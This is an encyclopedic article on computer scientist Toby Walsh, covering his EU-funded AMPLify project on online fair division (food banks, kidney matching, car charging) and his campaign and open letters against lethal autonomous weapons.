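# Toby Walsh: the AMPLify grant on fair allocation, the campaign against autonomous weapons, and views on AI risk

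## Walsh, the Berlin grant and the problem it set out to solve (2014–2016)

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist and professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. Other researchers know Walsh mainly for technical work on optimisation and on collective decisions, including the fair division of goods and costs. The public is more likely to know Walsh as a campaigner against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, or as the author of popular books on AI. In 2016, a year after the first open letter against such weapons, Walsh began a five-year project at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) with about €2.5 million from the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU. The project, called AMPLify for "Allocation Made PracticaL", was about rules for sharing things out.

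Walsh studied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. Much of his research since then has been in constraint programming, where a problem such as a timetable is described as a set of variables and restrictions, and a general-purpose program finds values that fit. A closely related problem is satisfiability, which means determining whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables in a logical formula makes it true. Walsh has also worked on social choice, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, such as the result of a vote or the division of goods. *Toby Walsh*, his personal page at the university, lists research posts in seven European countries. An older research page at UNSW adds that in Australia he was scientific director of NICTA, the national centre for information technology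 research, and then led the optimisation group at its successor, Data61.

The same older page lists who paid for the earlier work. The largest item is €1.5 million from Ireland's science foundation for constraint programming, from 2002 to 2007. Three grants between 2009 and 2016, totalling $1.2 million, came from AOARD, the Asian office of the US Air Force's basic research arm. Their titles ("Optimisation and Learning", "Lifelong Optimisation", "Meta-Optimisation") have nothing to do with weapons. The last grant covered 2015 and 2016, so a military research office was funding part of Walsh's optimisation work when the campaign against autonomous weapons began.

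Walsh's German connection began before AMPLify, when he won a Humboldt Research Award in 2014. The German prize brings established foreign academics to work with colleagues in Germany. The Humboldt Foundation dates the start of its support to 1 July 2014 and names his host as Torsten Schaub, a computer scientist at the University of Potsdam. According to the nomination, Walsh planned to work on the overlap between constraint programming and a related style of logic programming, and on the overlap between social choice and computer science, the area in which AMPLify later developed.

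### The grant

Advanced Grants fund established researchers to carry out a project of their choice at a host institution in Europe. *ERC Advanced Grant*, published on CORDIS (the European Commission's public database of the research it funds), set the maximum award at €2.5 million over five years. Applicants could request up to €1 million more, for instance to cover the start-up costs of moving to Europe to take up the grant. Research Professional News' *8 per cent success rate for ERC advanced grants* (2015) reported 190 awards from 2,287 proposals in the 2014 round. In the physical sciences and engineering division, which includes computer science, 83 of 1,057 proposals succeeded.

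The project's CORDIS entry, *Allocation Made PracticaL*, lists AMPLify under that 2014 call and gives a Berlin address for the host. The exact figures come from *AMPLify*, a data sheet on Fabio Disconzi's website that reproduces the EU's open data. It lists TU Berlin as the only participant and a total cost of €2,499,681, all of it covered by the EU. That is €319 below the basic ceiling, so the grant does not appear to include the extra money available for relocation.

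The data sheet lists the project's dates as 1 June 2016 to 31 May 2021 and labels it "TERMINATED", which could mean that it stopped early or merely that it is over. CORDIS's official *Periodic Reporting for period 3* covers 1 June 2019 to 30 November 2020. That period begins exactly three years after June 2016, which fits the listed start date. The report still refers to what "the rest of the project" would study, so if AMPLify did end early, it probably lost no more than its last six months. It is unclear whether it lost even those, and 31 May 2021 is best read as the planned end.

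Walsh kept the Australian posts after taking the grant. The Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam announced a talk for Thursday 6 July, a date that fits 2017, and introduced Walsh as guest professor at TU Berlin, professor at UNSW and leader of a research group at Data61. According to the Live Forever Club's undated profile *Toby Walsh*, Walsh was on unpaid leave from Sydney during the Berlin years. This is plausible, but the profile is weak evidence.

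### What the proposal promised

In the abstract on CORDIS, Walsh proposed to found a new field, "computational behavioural game theory", by working on one practical problem, the efficient and fair allocation of resources and costs.

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose, and it usually assumes that everyone calculates perfectly. Behavioural game theory replaces that assumption with evidence from experiments on how people behave. The computational part of the field deals with the difficulty of finding an allocation when there are many possibilities. Two items can go to two people in only four ways, but twenty items can go to ten people in 10<sup>20</sup> ways, too many to check one by one. A rule that is fair in theory is of little use if no computer can work out the allocation in time.

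Walsh complained that existing research dealt with "simple, abstract models like cake cutting", the problem of dividing one thing, all of it available from the start, among people who value different parts of it differently. The familiar solution for two people is that one cuts and the other chooses. Real allocation problems are messier because goods are often indivisible and arrive at different times, as do the people who want them. The abstract uses the term "asynchronicity" for this last feature and gives the growing number of online markets as an example.

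Walsh also meant to design rules that took account of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. It leads many people to turn down a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. Most allocation rules count only what people end up with. By that measure, promising someone a thing and later taking it back may look harmless, but it can still leave that person feeling cheated.

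According to the abstract, early case studies showed potential savings of up to 10% for one company, "worth tens of millions of dollars every year", and Walsh predicted a greater impact from the methods still to come. These figures imply that the company was spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on whatever the researchers had examined. But the abstract doesn't name the company or explain how the 10% was calculated, and the figure is an upper limit from the applicants' own studies. The publication list in *AMPLify* includes a 2016 article on sharing transport costs, which sounds like the right sort of problem, but nothing ties it to the 10%. It is safer to treat the number as part of a funding pitch than as a result.

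Some of this was less new than the talk of a new field suggests. Walsh's older page at UNSW already includes the questions of how to divide contested resources between several parties and how to send taxis to jobs as they come in. Walsh had also worked on a version of cake cutting in which people come and go during the cutting. UNSW's *Algorithmic Decision Theory*, the page of a research group that Walsh founded, describes much the same mixture of game theory, AI and economics, without the psychology. The behavioural part was the main novelty, but it faded. The third-period report on CORDIS places the project between social choice, game theory and optimisation, emphasises computation, and does not mention loss aversion or how people behave.

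### Two people, a bicycle and a guitar

A small example can introduce the few terms that researchers in this field use with exact meanings. Suppose Ana and Ben have to share a bicycle and a guitar. They can't divide either item or pay each other. Each spreads ten points over the two items according to how much they value them. Ana gives the bicycle 6 and the guitar 4, while Ben gives the bicycle 9 and the guitar 1.

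They need a mechanism, a fixed rule that decides who gets what based on what people say they want. An obvious one gives each item to whoever reports more points for it. Ben then gets the bicycle and Ana the guitar. This division is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other division makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Ana could gain only by taking Ben's bicycle, and Ben could gain only by taking Ana's guitar as well.

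The rule has two problems, though. The division is not *envy-free*, which would require that nobody value another's share above their own, because Ana values her share at 4 and Ben's at 6. Ana can also do better by lying, so the rule is not *strategy-proof*, which would require that nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. If she claims that the bicycle is worth all ten points to her and the guitar nothing, she gets the bicycle, and Ben gets the guitar because his 1 beats her 0. Ana goes from 4 to 6, while Ben drops from 9 to 1.

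Both of them prefer the bicycle, so whoever goes without it will envy whoever has it. No rule that has to hand out the items can prevent this. The only envy-free outcome is to throw away both the bicycle and the guitar, which is about as far from Pareto efficient as an outcome can be.

The usual response is to toss a fair coin for the bicycle and another for the guitar. Before the tosses, Ana can expect 3 points from the bicycle and 2 from the guitar, and Ben can expect 4.5 and 0.5, so each expects 5 in total. They have the same chance of getting each item, so neither has reason to envy the other. Researchers call this envy-free *ex ante*, because neither envies the other's expected share. It is not envy-free *ex post*, for the shares actually received, because one person always ends up without the bicycle, and half the time that person doesn't get the guitar either.

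Coin tossing is strategy-proof because the outcome doesn't depend on what Ana and Ben say. But this means it also can't reflect how much more the bicycle matters to Ben. In a different lottery, Ana gets the guitar outright and a one-in-six chance of the bicycle, and Ben gets the other five chances in six. Ana still expects 4 + 1 = 5, but Ben now expects 7.5 instead of 5. Since Ben gains and Ana loses nothing, the coin tosses were not Pareto efficient, judged by expected shares. The new lottery is also envy-free ex ante, because Ana values Ben's chances at 5, the same as her own share, and Ben values Ana's share at only 2.5.

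The problem with always using that lottery is that its odds can be calculated only from what Ana and Ben report. One mechanism that produces these odds picks the lottery with the largest product of the two expected values, here 5 × 7.5. It is efficient and fair in expectation, but people can gain by lying. If Ana exaggerates and reports 8 for the bicycle and 2 for the guitar, the same calculation still gives her the guitar but raises her chance of the bicycle from one in six to three in eight. By her true values, she now expects 4 + 2.25 = 6.25, and Ben's expected value falls to about 5.6.

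Strategy-proofness is easy to restore with a rule that gives Ana everything, whatever anyone says, because tactics can't change the result. This rule is also Pareto efficient, but Ben gets nothing. Even with only two people and two items, each of these rules lacks at least one property that a reasonable person might want. Much of the work on fair division consists of finding out which properties can be combined and what is lost when one is missing.

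### When the items arrive one at a time

All of this assumed that Ana and Ben could see both items before dividing them. In *online fair division* the items arrive one at a time, and each has to go to someone before anybody knows what comes next. ("Online" here has nothing to do with the internet.)

Suppose the bicycle arrives on Monday, when nobody knows that a guitar will follow. The good lottery would give Ana only a one-in-six chance of the bicycle, which was fair only because she was also getting the guitar. If nothing else comes, Ana has a prospect worth 1 to her and values Ben's at 5. A rule that must be envy-free ex ante at every stage therefore has to offer the bicycle at even odds. When the guitar arrives on Tuesday, it has to go at even odds too, because Ana and Ben had equal chances of the bicycle and either would envy the other for having better odds on the guitar. Each ends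 up with 5 points, and Ben misses the extra 2.5 he could have had without making Ana worse off. The items and their values are the same as before, but the odds for the bicycle had to be set on Monday. The rule could have given Ana the lower odds in case a guitar came, but if none did, she would be left with only the smaller chance of the bicycle.

Honesty also becomes more complicated. Many people would instinctively favour whoever has received least so far. Under such a rule, someone who accepts something small today can lose their turn when something better comes tomorrow, so they may benefit from pretending not to want it. Whether they benefit depends on what comes tomorrow, which neither they nor the rule's designer knows.

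Fair allocation is even harder when people also come and go. A donated kidney cannot wait for a better-matched patient who may join the list next month, and it is unclear what envy should mean between two patients who were never on the list together. By the third reporting period, this problem had become AMPLify's main focus. In all three models that CORDIS describes, for food banks, organ matching and electric car charging, goods or people arrive over time.

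## What the grant produced: food banks, kidneys and car charging (2015–2020)

The food bank model is older than the grant. Around 2015, Walsh's group in Sydney was helping Foodbank Australia, which collects donated food and passes it on to charities. The researchers had already built an app to plan its truck routes, and they then worked on how to divide the food among the charities. *Online Fair Division* (2015), by Aleksandrov, Aziz, Walsh and others, treats this as online fair division because food arrives throughout the day and must be allocated quickly.

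The paper compares two rules. Under both, each charity says only whether it wants an item, not how much. LIKE draws lots among all the charities that want the item. BALANCED LIKE limits the draw to whichever of those charities have received the fewest items so far.

Suppose two charities both want the same four items and value each at 1. Under LIKE, a coin toss decides who gets each item, so there is a 1/8 chance that one charity gets all four. The other charity's clients then go unfed that night, which is why the researchers wanted an alternative. Under BALANCED LIKE, whoever loses the toss for the first item gets the second, and the same happens with the third and fourth, so each charity always gets two.

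### Why a charity might turn down food

Balancing creates a reason to lie. In an example from the same paper, items a, b and c arrive in that order. Charity 1 wants all three, charity 2 wants a and c, and charity 3 wants only b. If everyone is honest, BALANCED LIKE can play out in four ways:

| a goes to | b goes to | c goes to | Probability | Items for charity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
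| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |

If charity 1 wins the toss for a, it gets nothing more, because its rival for each later item still has no items. If it loses, it tosses with charity 3 for b. If it wins b, it has as many items as charity 2, so they toss for c. If it loses b, it gets c without a toss, because charity 2 already has an item. On average, charity 1 receives 1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 9/8 items.

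If charity 1 pretends not to want a, charity 2 gets it automatically, the first row of the table drops out, and the probabilities of the other three rows double. Charity 1's expected share rises from 9/8 to 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/4, and so does charity 2's. Both gains come from charity 3, whose expected share falls from 3/4 of an item to 1/2. That is what it would have had under LIKE, so the lie removes all the protection that balancing gave it. The same lie wouldn't help charity 1 under LIKE, because past items don't count there and declining a would only lose it an even chance of getting that item.

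To cheat like this, charity 1 has to know which items are coming and who will want them. Aleksandrov and colleagues call that a strong assumption. In *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities* (2020), first presented in 2019, Aleksandrov and Walsh therefore define a weaker property, online strategy-proofness, and show that BALANCED LIKE has it. This property ignores future items and requires only that a charity cannot lie about the current item to raise what it expects from the items that have arrived so far. By turning down item a, charity 1 expects half an item less at first but gains more later, so a rule can be online strategy-proof and still reward this lie.

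Walsh's *Allocation in Practice* (2014) points out that a food bank repeats its task every day, with similar amounts of food and the same sort of charities. This regularity helps charities foresee what will arrive. For example, a manager who has seen the same bakery van arrive every Friday for a year can predict quite a lot about future deliveries.

*Expected Outcomes and Manipulations in Online Fair Division* (2020), which dates from a 2017 conference, gives a different defence of BALANCED LIKE. In it, Aleksandrov and Walsh prove that working out a profitable lie is computationally intractable in general. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so a profitable lie can still be easy to find in a small case like the four-row example above.

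In the 2015 paper's experiments with two to five charities and up to ten items, strategic bidding often left the worst-off charity slightly better off than honest bidding did. The worst-off charity did better under BALANCED LIKE than under LIKE in all of these experiments.

### What the two rules can guarantee

So far every wanted item has been worth the same. Suppose a charity takes a box of biscuits it values at 1 in the morning, and a crate of meat it values at 9 arrives in the afternoon. If another charity wants the meat but had no use for the biscuits, BALANCED LIKE gives it the meat without a toss. The charity with the biscuits then envies the other badly, and could have foreseen that it would. Aleksandrov and colleagues therefore suggest BALANCED LIKE if the food bank can make up parcels of similar value, and LIKE if it can't.

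The main results of the 2015 and 2019 papers look like this:

| Property | LIKE, items worth 0 or 1 | LIKE, any values | BALANCED LIKE, items worth 0 or 1 | BALANCED LIKE, any values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | yes | yes | only with two charities | no |
| Online strategy-proof | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Envy-free ex ante | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Envy ex post of at most one item's worth | no | no | yes | no |
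| Pareto efficient | yes | no | yes | no |

Aleksandrov and Walsh also proved that any strategy-proof and ex ante envy-free rule must give each charity the same chance of each item as LIKE does, provided the rule never gives an item to a charity that doesn't want it when another does. Such rules can differ only in how one draw depends on another. ONLINE RANDOM PRIORITY, for instance, draws a single ranking of the charities at the start and gives every item to the highest-ranked charity that wants it. It is essentially the only rule that is strategy-proof, envy-free ex ante and Pareto efficient ex post. But when two charities want the same four items, one of them always gets all four, which makes the rule a very poor choice for a food bank even though it improves on LIKE in theory.

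Another theorem in that paper generalizes the problem Ana and Ben had with the bicycle and the guitar. If values can differ, no online rule is both envy-free and Pareto efficient ex ante, although a rule can be both when all the items are available from the start.

Researchers have since looked for weaker guarantees that a rule can meet. In their survey, also called *Online Fair Division* (2019), Aleksandrov and Walsh report a result by other researchers that under random allocation, envy per item shrinks towards zero as more items arrive. They also discuss rules that may take back some items and reassign them. A third paper with the same main title, *Online Fair Division: Pushing the Frontier of Approximate Proportionality*, appeared in 2026. A division is proportional if each of *n* people gets at least 1/*n* of the total by their own valuation, and approximate versions require only something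 close to that. The 2026 paper's bibliography includes both the food bank paper and the survey, along with newer work on rules that use predictions.

### Kidneys from deceased donors

The organ-matching work came closest to a real decision. In Australia, about 85% of transplanted kidneys came from deceased donors in 2016, according to Walsh's *Deceased Organ Matching in Australia* (2017). The average age of these donors rose from 32 in 1989 to 46 in 2014, partly because fewer people were dying on the roads. Walsh began working with the Organ and Tissue Authority, the government body in charge, which wanted a rule that took age into account.

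In *Fairness in Deceased Organ Matching* (2018), Mattei, Saffidine and Walsh describe the existing rule as "first come, first served", which is a considerable simplification. An official notice, *Changes to Australian Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation* (2021), describes a points system in use since 1992. It counted tissue match, time on dialysis, whether the patient was a child, the balance of kidneys between states, and sensitisation (high levels of antibodies that make a donor hard to find). It did not compare how long a kidney was likely to last with how long the patient was likely to live.

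A 70-year-old could therefore receive a 30-year-old's kidney and die with decades of use left in it. A young patient could receive an old kidney that soon failed, then need another transplant that was harder to match because the first had sensitised their immune system. The previous rule also wasted time, because surgeons turned down old kidneys on behalf of young patients until the offer reached someone older.

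The Authority had decided to use two scores from 0 to 100, where lower is better. The KDPI rates the kidney, mainly on the donor's age and health, and the EPTS rates how long the patient can expect to survive after a transplant. In *Mechanisms for Online Organ Matching* (2017), Mattei, Saffidine and Walsh propose a simple rule, MIN, which gives each kidney to the compatible patient whose EPTS is closest to the kidney's KDPI. Waiting time breaks ties. They compare MIN with BOX, the Authority's own candidate, which sorts possible matches into five broad classes. BOX puts patients with an EPTS of 25 or less first in line for kidneys with a KDPI of 50 or less.

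To test the rules, the researchers built a simulator from data the Authority provided for 2010 to 2014. It generated about 340 donors a year, with an average of 1.72 usable kidneys each, and a waiting list of about 1,200. Patients joined the list, aged, died or left. The researchers ran the simulator a thousand times for eight simulated years and discarded the first four years of each run, leaving roughly 2,300 transplants per run. They tried each rule with matching within states and with matching nationwide.

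MIN won easily. With national matching, 99% of patients got a kidney within five points of their own score. The researchers also counted patients who could in theory have swapped kidneys with a later recipient, so that one match improved and the other got no worse. There were about 938 such patients under BOX and fewer than four under MIN. (Nobody could really make these swaps, since kidneys don't keep.)

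MIN did well largely because the researchers define a good match as a small gap between KDPI and EPTS, which is what MIN minimises. The simulator also checked compatibility by blood type only. Tissue matching and antibodies greatly shrink the pool of suitable patients, and MIN would find fewer close scores in a smaller pool.

Patients can sometimes get a better kidney by delaying when they join the list. Suppose two patients join together, a kidney with a KDPI of 50 arrives, and then a perfect one with a KDPI of 0. Whoever got the first kidney would have done better to join later. Mattei and colleagues use this case to prove that no online rule can always remove the incentive to delay. But the possible gain depends on the rule. With perfect foresight and luck in every tie, about 961 patients per run could have got a better kidney by joining late under BOX, and their best possible gain averaged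 51 points. Under MIN, the figures were 138 patients and 3 points.

### Old and young, large states and small

In the 2018 paper's simulation, BOX made the patients with the best survival prospects wait around 20% less than everyone else, while waiting times under MIN hardly depended on the score. Mattei and colleagues consider this procedure fair and count it in MIN's favour. One could reply that a transplant does more for a patient with forty years ahead, and the simulations can't show which idea of fairness is better.

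Geography mattered more than either rule. New South Wales began 2014 with 474 people on its waiting list and gave 152 of them a kidney. South Australia began with 64 and performed 67 transplants, including some for people who joined during the year. Patients waited about three years in New South Wales and about one year in South Australia. National matching would even this out, but the researchers estimated that it would have sent 83 of the year's 614 kidneys from other states to New South Wales. They advised the Authority to campaign for more donors there, and learned that it had already started.

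Blood type raised a similar problem. People with type B made up 14.4% of the waiting list but only 10.1% of donors. Type O kidneys can go to anyone, so the researchers calculated how many to give to patients with other blood types in order to make the worst-served group as well off as possible. They found that 5.7% of O kidneys should be offered to B patients. This would make O and B patients equally well off, but both groups would still be worse off than A and AB patients because they cannot receive A or AB kidneys. The researchers again advised the Authority to look for more donors, this time of types O and B.

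### What Australia adopted

Australia changed its rule on 4 May 2021 but did not choose MIN. The new system keeps tiers and points and adds a rough form of survival matching. Neither the 2021 notice nor the later consultation slides mention MIN or its inventors.

OrganMatch's *Principles of the Kidney Matching Algorithms* (2025) sets out the version in force from 22 July 2025. At national level, very highly sensitised patients come first. A tier for well-matched patients ranks below them and urgent cases, and most of it is open only to those with an EPTS of 25 or less, the same threshold as in BOX. Within each state, priority goes to patients whose EPTS exceeds the kidney's KDPI by no more than 50. For a kidney with a KDPI of 20, that covers everyone with an EPTS up to 70, so tissue match and time on dialysis decide between a patient at 22 and another at 68. Under MIN, the kidney would go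 to the patient at 22.

The state rule also doesn't protect young patients from lower-quality kidneys. It keeps excellent kidneys away from patients with poor prospects, but when a kidney has a KDPI of 80, every patient is in the priority group, including the youngest. Clinics can protect their young patients by setting a maximum KDPI for each of them.

The loose rule had the effects one would expect. ANZDATA's *Australian Transplant Waiting List* (2022), from the transplant registry, said that access for people over 65 should be monitored. ANZSN's *Kidney Allocation Algorithm Revision Stakeholder Consultation* (2023), prepared for kidney specialists, reported that fewer good kidneys were going to patients with a poor prognosis, and that the transplant rate for over-65s had fallen. It called hard cut-offs potentially "unfairly arbitrary" and concluded that saving substantially more years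 of life would take a limit of 20 to 30 points instead of 50. One option under discussion gave the most points to like-for-like matches, which is close to the idea behind MIN. Nothing shows that the option came from MIN, and the US was developing a similar formula. The 2025 rules still had the cut-off of 50.

Practice moved away from the researchers' proposal on blood types. According to the 2023 slides, the gaps between blood groups had widened since the reform, and type B patients got transplants at the lowest rate. Yet in 2024 Queensland stopped passing O kidneys to B patients from its waiting-time list, and by 2025 all the state-level rules reserved O kidneys for O patients.

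### Cars, chores and reviewers

Charging electric cars is an online problem because a station has to promise slots to the cars already there without knowing which others will arrive, or when. The paper on this in the CORDIS list, by Gerding, Walsh and five others in 2019, treats charging as a case of dividing "perishable goods". A slot that nobody uses at noon can't be used later, so holding capacity back for later arrivals can waste it.

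Another 2019 paper, by Aziz, Caragiannis, Igarashi and Walsh, is about dividing goods and chores together. The same task can be a benefit to one person and a burden to another, as when one housemate enjoys cooking and another would pay to avoid it. A common fairness standard for goods allows envy that would vanish if one item were removed from the other person's share. When chores are included, the item removed may instead be a chore from the envious person's own share.

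Peer selection is a different kind of collective decision, in which a group chooses winners instead of sharing out goods. If 20 scientists each submit a proposal, five can get funding, and the applicants review one another, anyone can improve their own chances by marking down a strong rival. The title of the 2019 paper by Aziz, Lev, Mattei, Rosenschein and Walsh lists the methods it uses to make peer selection strategy-proof: "randomization, partitioning, and apportionment".

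In a simple version, the organisers split the scientists into four groups of five, and each reviewer divides 100 points among proposals from other groups. Each group gets places in proportion to its points, and these go to its highest-scoring proposals. A group with 560 of the 2,000 points is due 1.4 of the five places, so it gets one place and a 40% chance of a second. Reviewers can't improve their own chances by lying, because scientists in other groups decide both how many points their group gets and how its proposals rank.

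Keeping reviewers honest has a drawback here too. If the five best proposals are all in one group, the other 15 reviewers can give that group at most 1,500 points, which is worth 3.75 places, so at least one of the five must lose.

### The publications and the proposal

CORDIS lists 35 publications for AMPLify. Judging by their titles, 19 are about allocation, matching or sharing costs. Six more are about other collective decisions and ways of gaming a system, such as voting in parliaments, fixing tournaments and inflating citation scores. Another six are on optimisation, constraint programming and related technical fields. The last four are about AI and society, including an article on the technological singularity and a survey of opinion on automation and jobs.

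On allocation, the project largely did what Walsh had proposed. About half of the 19 papers deal with goods or people that arrive over time, the main feature he had said was missing from the older models. Costs got much less attention, with one title on sharing transport costs and two that involve chores. In 2014 Walsh had also pointed out that charities differ in how many people they can feed and that a food bank has to plan deliveries as well as divide the food. The main food bank theorems treat all charities alike and do not cover deliveries. The 2015 paper ended with a plan to put a rule into use, but the later theoretical papers use the food bank as an example and report no trial there.

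The titles also indicate that the behavioural part of the plan faded. None mentions loss aversion or an experiment on how people act when a rule divides things between them. The jobs survey asked people for their opinions about automation, not how they act under such a rule. The kidney studies used real data on donors and patients, but the patients who joined late to get a better kidney were simulated.

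None of the papers' titles concerns weapons. The only military connection is funding from AOARD, the US Air Force research office, which both of the longer kidney papers acknowledge alongside support from the European Research Council.

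## The letters against autonomous weapons and what became of them (2015–2026)

Walsh campaigned against autonomous weapons before and during the Berlin project. In *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, Walsh mentions organising debates on these weapons at the two leading AI conferences in 2013 and 2014. Two international open letters followed, then a boycott and about half a dozen talks at UN meetings.

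### The letter of July 2015

On 28 July 2015, Walsh and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, announced the first letter at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter and verified the signatures.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example is an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as drones whose pilots make all the targeting decisions. The letter calls for a ban narrower than this definition, covering only "offensive" weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but explains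 neither term.

The signatories mentioned that such weapons might save soldiers' lives or make it easier to start a war, but they didn't try to settle that question. They were more worried about an arms race. They expected the weapons to be feasible within years, and thought that if one major power pressed ahead, others would almost inevitably follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons don't need expensive materials that are hard to get, so the signatories thought armies could mass-produce them until they became "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach the black market, and terrorists, dictators and warlords would buy them. The signatories also appealed to researchers' concern for their own field, warning that a public backlash against AI weapons could hold back useful applications of AI.

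Counts of the signatures differ, mainly because people could keep signing. On launch day, Walsh reported more than 1,000 researchers in The Conversation's *Open letter*. A day later, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). An undated copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition that campaigns for a ban, gives a total of 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981 (about 15%) worked in AI or robotics. By August 2017, over 20,000 people had signed, including more than 3,100 researchers, according to CORDIS's *Trending Science*. The institute's counter had reached 34,378 by 2026.

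### Company founders and a prime minister

Walsh released the second letter in August 2017, when the same conference met in Melbourne. According to the Future of Life Institute's press release *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries signed it, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman. They addressed it to the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. These states had agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks in a group of governmental experts. The group's first meeting was due the day the letter came out, but the UN had cancelled it because a few states had not paid their contributions.

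The press release announced a call for a ban, but the letter, reprinted in full in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, never uses the word "ban". The founders asked governments to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians and avoid destabilising effects, and to double their efforts at the postponed meeting. A founder could therefore sign without endorsing a ban. Walsh told the magazine that a ban was probably the best method, and that the letter was meant to show industry shared the researchers' concerns. The CORDIS news item described Walsh only as a professor in Australia, although the EU was funding the Berlin project at the time.

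Walsh also organised a third letter, *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), which went to Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, on 2 November. It asked him to make Australia the 20th country to support a ban and to commit the country to working for a new treaty. In *Dear Prime Minister, we'd like you to join the call*, published in The Conversation, Walsh counted 122 signatories from Australian universities and research bodies. They included Haris Aziz, who had worked with him on food banks, and Abdallah Saffidine, who had worked with him on kidneys. Hundreds of Canadian experts sent a similar letter to their own prime minister. By April 2018, 22 states supported a ban, but Australia did not.

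### The boycott of KAIST and the ban from Russia

The 2018 boycott had a much smaller target: KAIST, South Korea's leading research university. In February, a Korean newspaper reported that KAIST had opened a centre for defence AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems, and that the centre would join "the global competition to develop autonomous arms". The researchers asked KAIST for assurances. Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* quotes Russell as saying that Walsh waited two weeks before proposing the boycott.

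The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) has 57 signatories from 30 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to its research until Shin promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin gave public assurances almost immediately. Walsh consulted the other signatories and called off the boycott, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018) reported on 9 April. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory, according to Crowder (2018) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

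The boycott threat had a clearer effect than any other action in the campaign, since KAIST made a public promise within days. It is less clear what the promise changed, because KAIST denied ever intending to build autonomous weapons and did not promise to close the centre. Discover's headline that the threat terminated a "killer robot" project is therefore an overstatement.

On 16 June 2022, Russia indefinitely barred 121 Australians, including Walsh, from the country. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blacklists 121 Australians, Including Defense Officials and Journalists* (2022), the foreign ministry accused them of promoting a "Russophobic agenda" and said it was responding to Australian sanctions. Walsh pointed out in The Conversation's *Bet you're on the list* that one air force officer was listed twice, so the ban covered only 120 people.

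Walsh told the UK Parliament that Russia had imposed the ban because of public criticism of its military's use of AI. UNSW's *AI weaponry should be banned from the battlefield* also attributes the ban to Walsh questioning Russian claims about an AI-powered weapon. This would explain why a computer scientist was on a list with generals and journalists, but Russia announced only general reasons about sanctions and hostility.

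### Walsh's reasons

Walsh doesn't oppose all military uses of AI. He told Times Higher Education that clearing minefields was "a perfect job for a robot", and in his evidence to Parliament he approved of AI in military logistics. Accepting money from a US Air Force office for optimisation research was therefore consistent with campaigning against one kind of weapon.

Walsh objects to letting machines decide whom to kill. In 2017 he told IEEE Spectrum that in the short term he worried "more about stupid AI than smart AI", because armies would give these decisions to machines that could not follow the laws of war. He expected that as the machines improved, the main danger would become their effect on the balance of power. An army normally needs many people willing to fight, but with autonomous weapons one programmer could control a whole army.

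The 2023 evidence adds the risk of a war nobody intended. Trading programs can react to one another so quickly that prices crash within minutes, and stock exchanges respond by halting trading and cancelling transactions. Opposing weapon systems on the Korean border could set each other off in the same way, but nobody can undo the start of a war. Walsh also argues that only people can be held to account for a killing, and that autonomous weapons would make it harder to find out who was behind an attack. He gives the example of drone attacks on a Russian air base in Syria, where it was already unclear who was responsible.

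In *Beware the Killer Robots*, Walsh (2017) says he campaigns for a ban because there will be an arms race without one. He has also given more personal reasons. He told IEEE Spectrum that it sickened him to think that the technologies he and his colleagues worked on might cause such harm. In UNSW's *AI Insider* (2025), he spoke of his responsibility as a scientist and as a citizen of a country that develops and sells military technology. Any AI researcher could give these reasons, and none of them depends on his work on fair division.

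### Would anyone obey a ban?

In 2015, the journalist Evan Ackerman argued in IEEE Spectrum that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes the article at length. Mary-Anne Williams, a robotics researcher in Sydney, signed the 2015 letter but told Bhandari (2017) that a ban alone would not work against rogue states and terrorists because they ignore international law. She also feared that a ban might stop countries such as Australia from developing defences.

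In the launch-day article, Walsh conceded that a few lines of code could turn an autonomous car into a weapon, and that a ban would not stop the technology from being developed. He expects a ban to work through stigma. His example is the UN protocol against blinding lasers, which came into force in 1998. Surgeons use the same technology to correct eyesight, but no arms company sells lasers designed to blind. Terrorists could still make autonomous weapons, but they would have to develop them themselves. *Why we should ban killer robots* (Walsh, 2015) adds the example of landmines, which still exist, although states have destroyed more than 40 million of them since the 1997 treaty.

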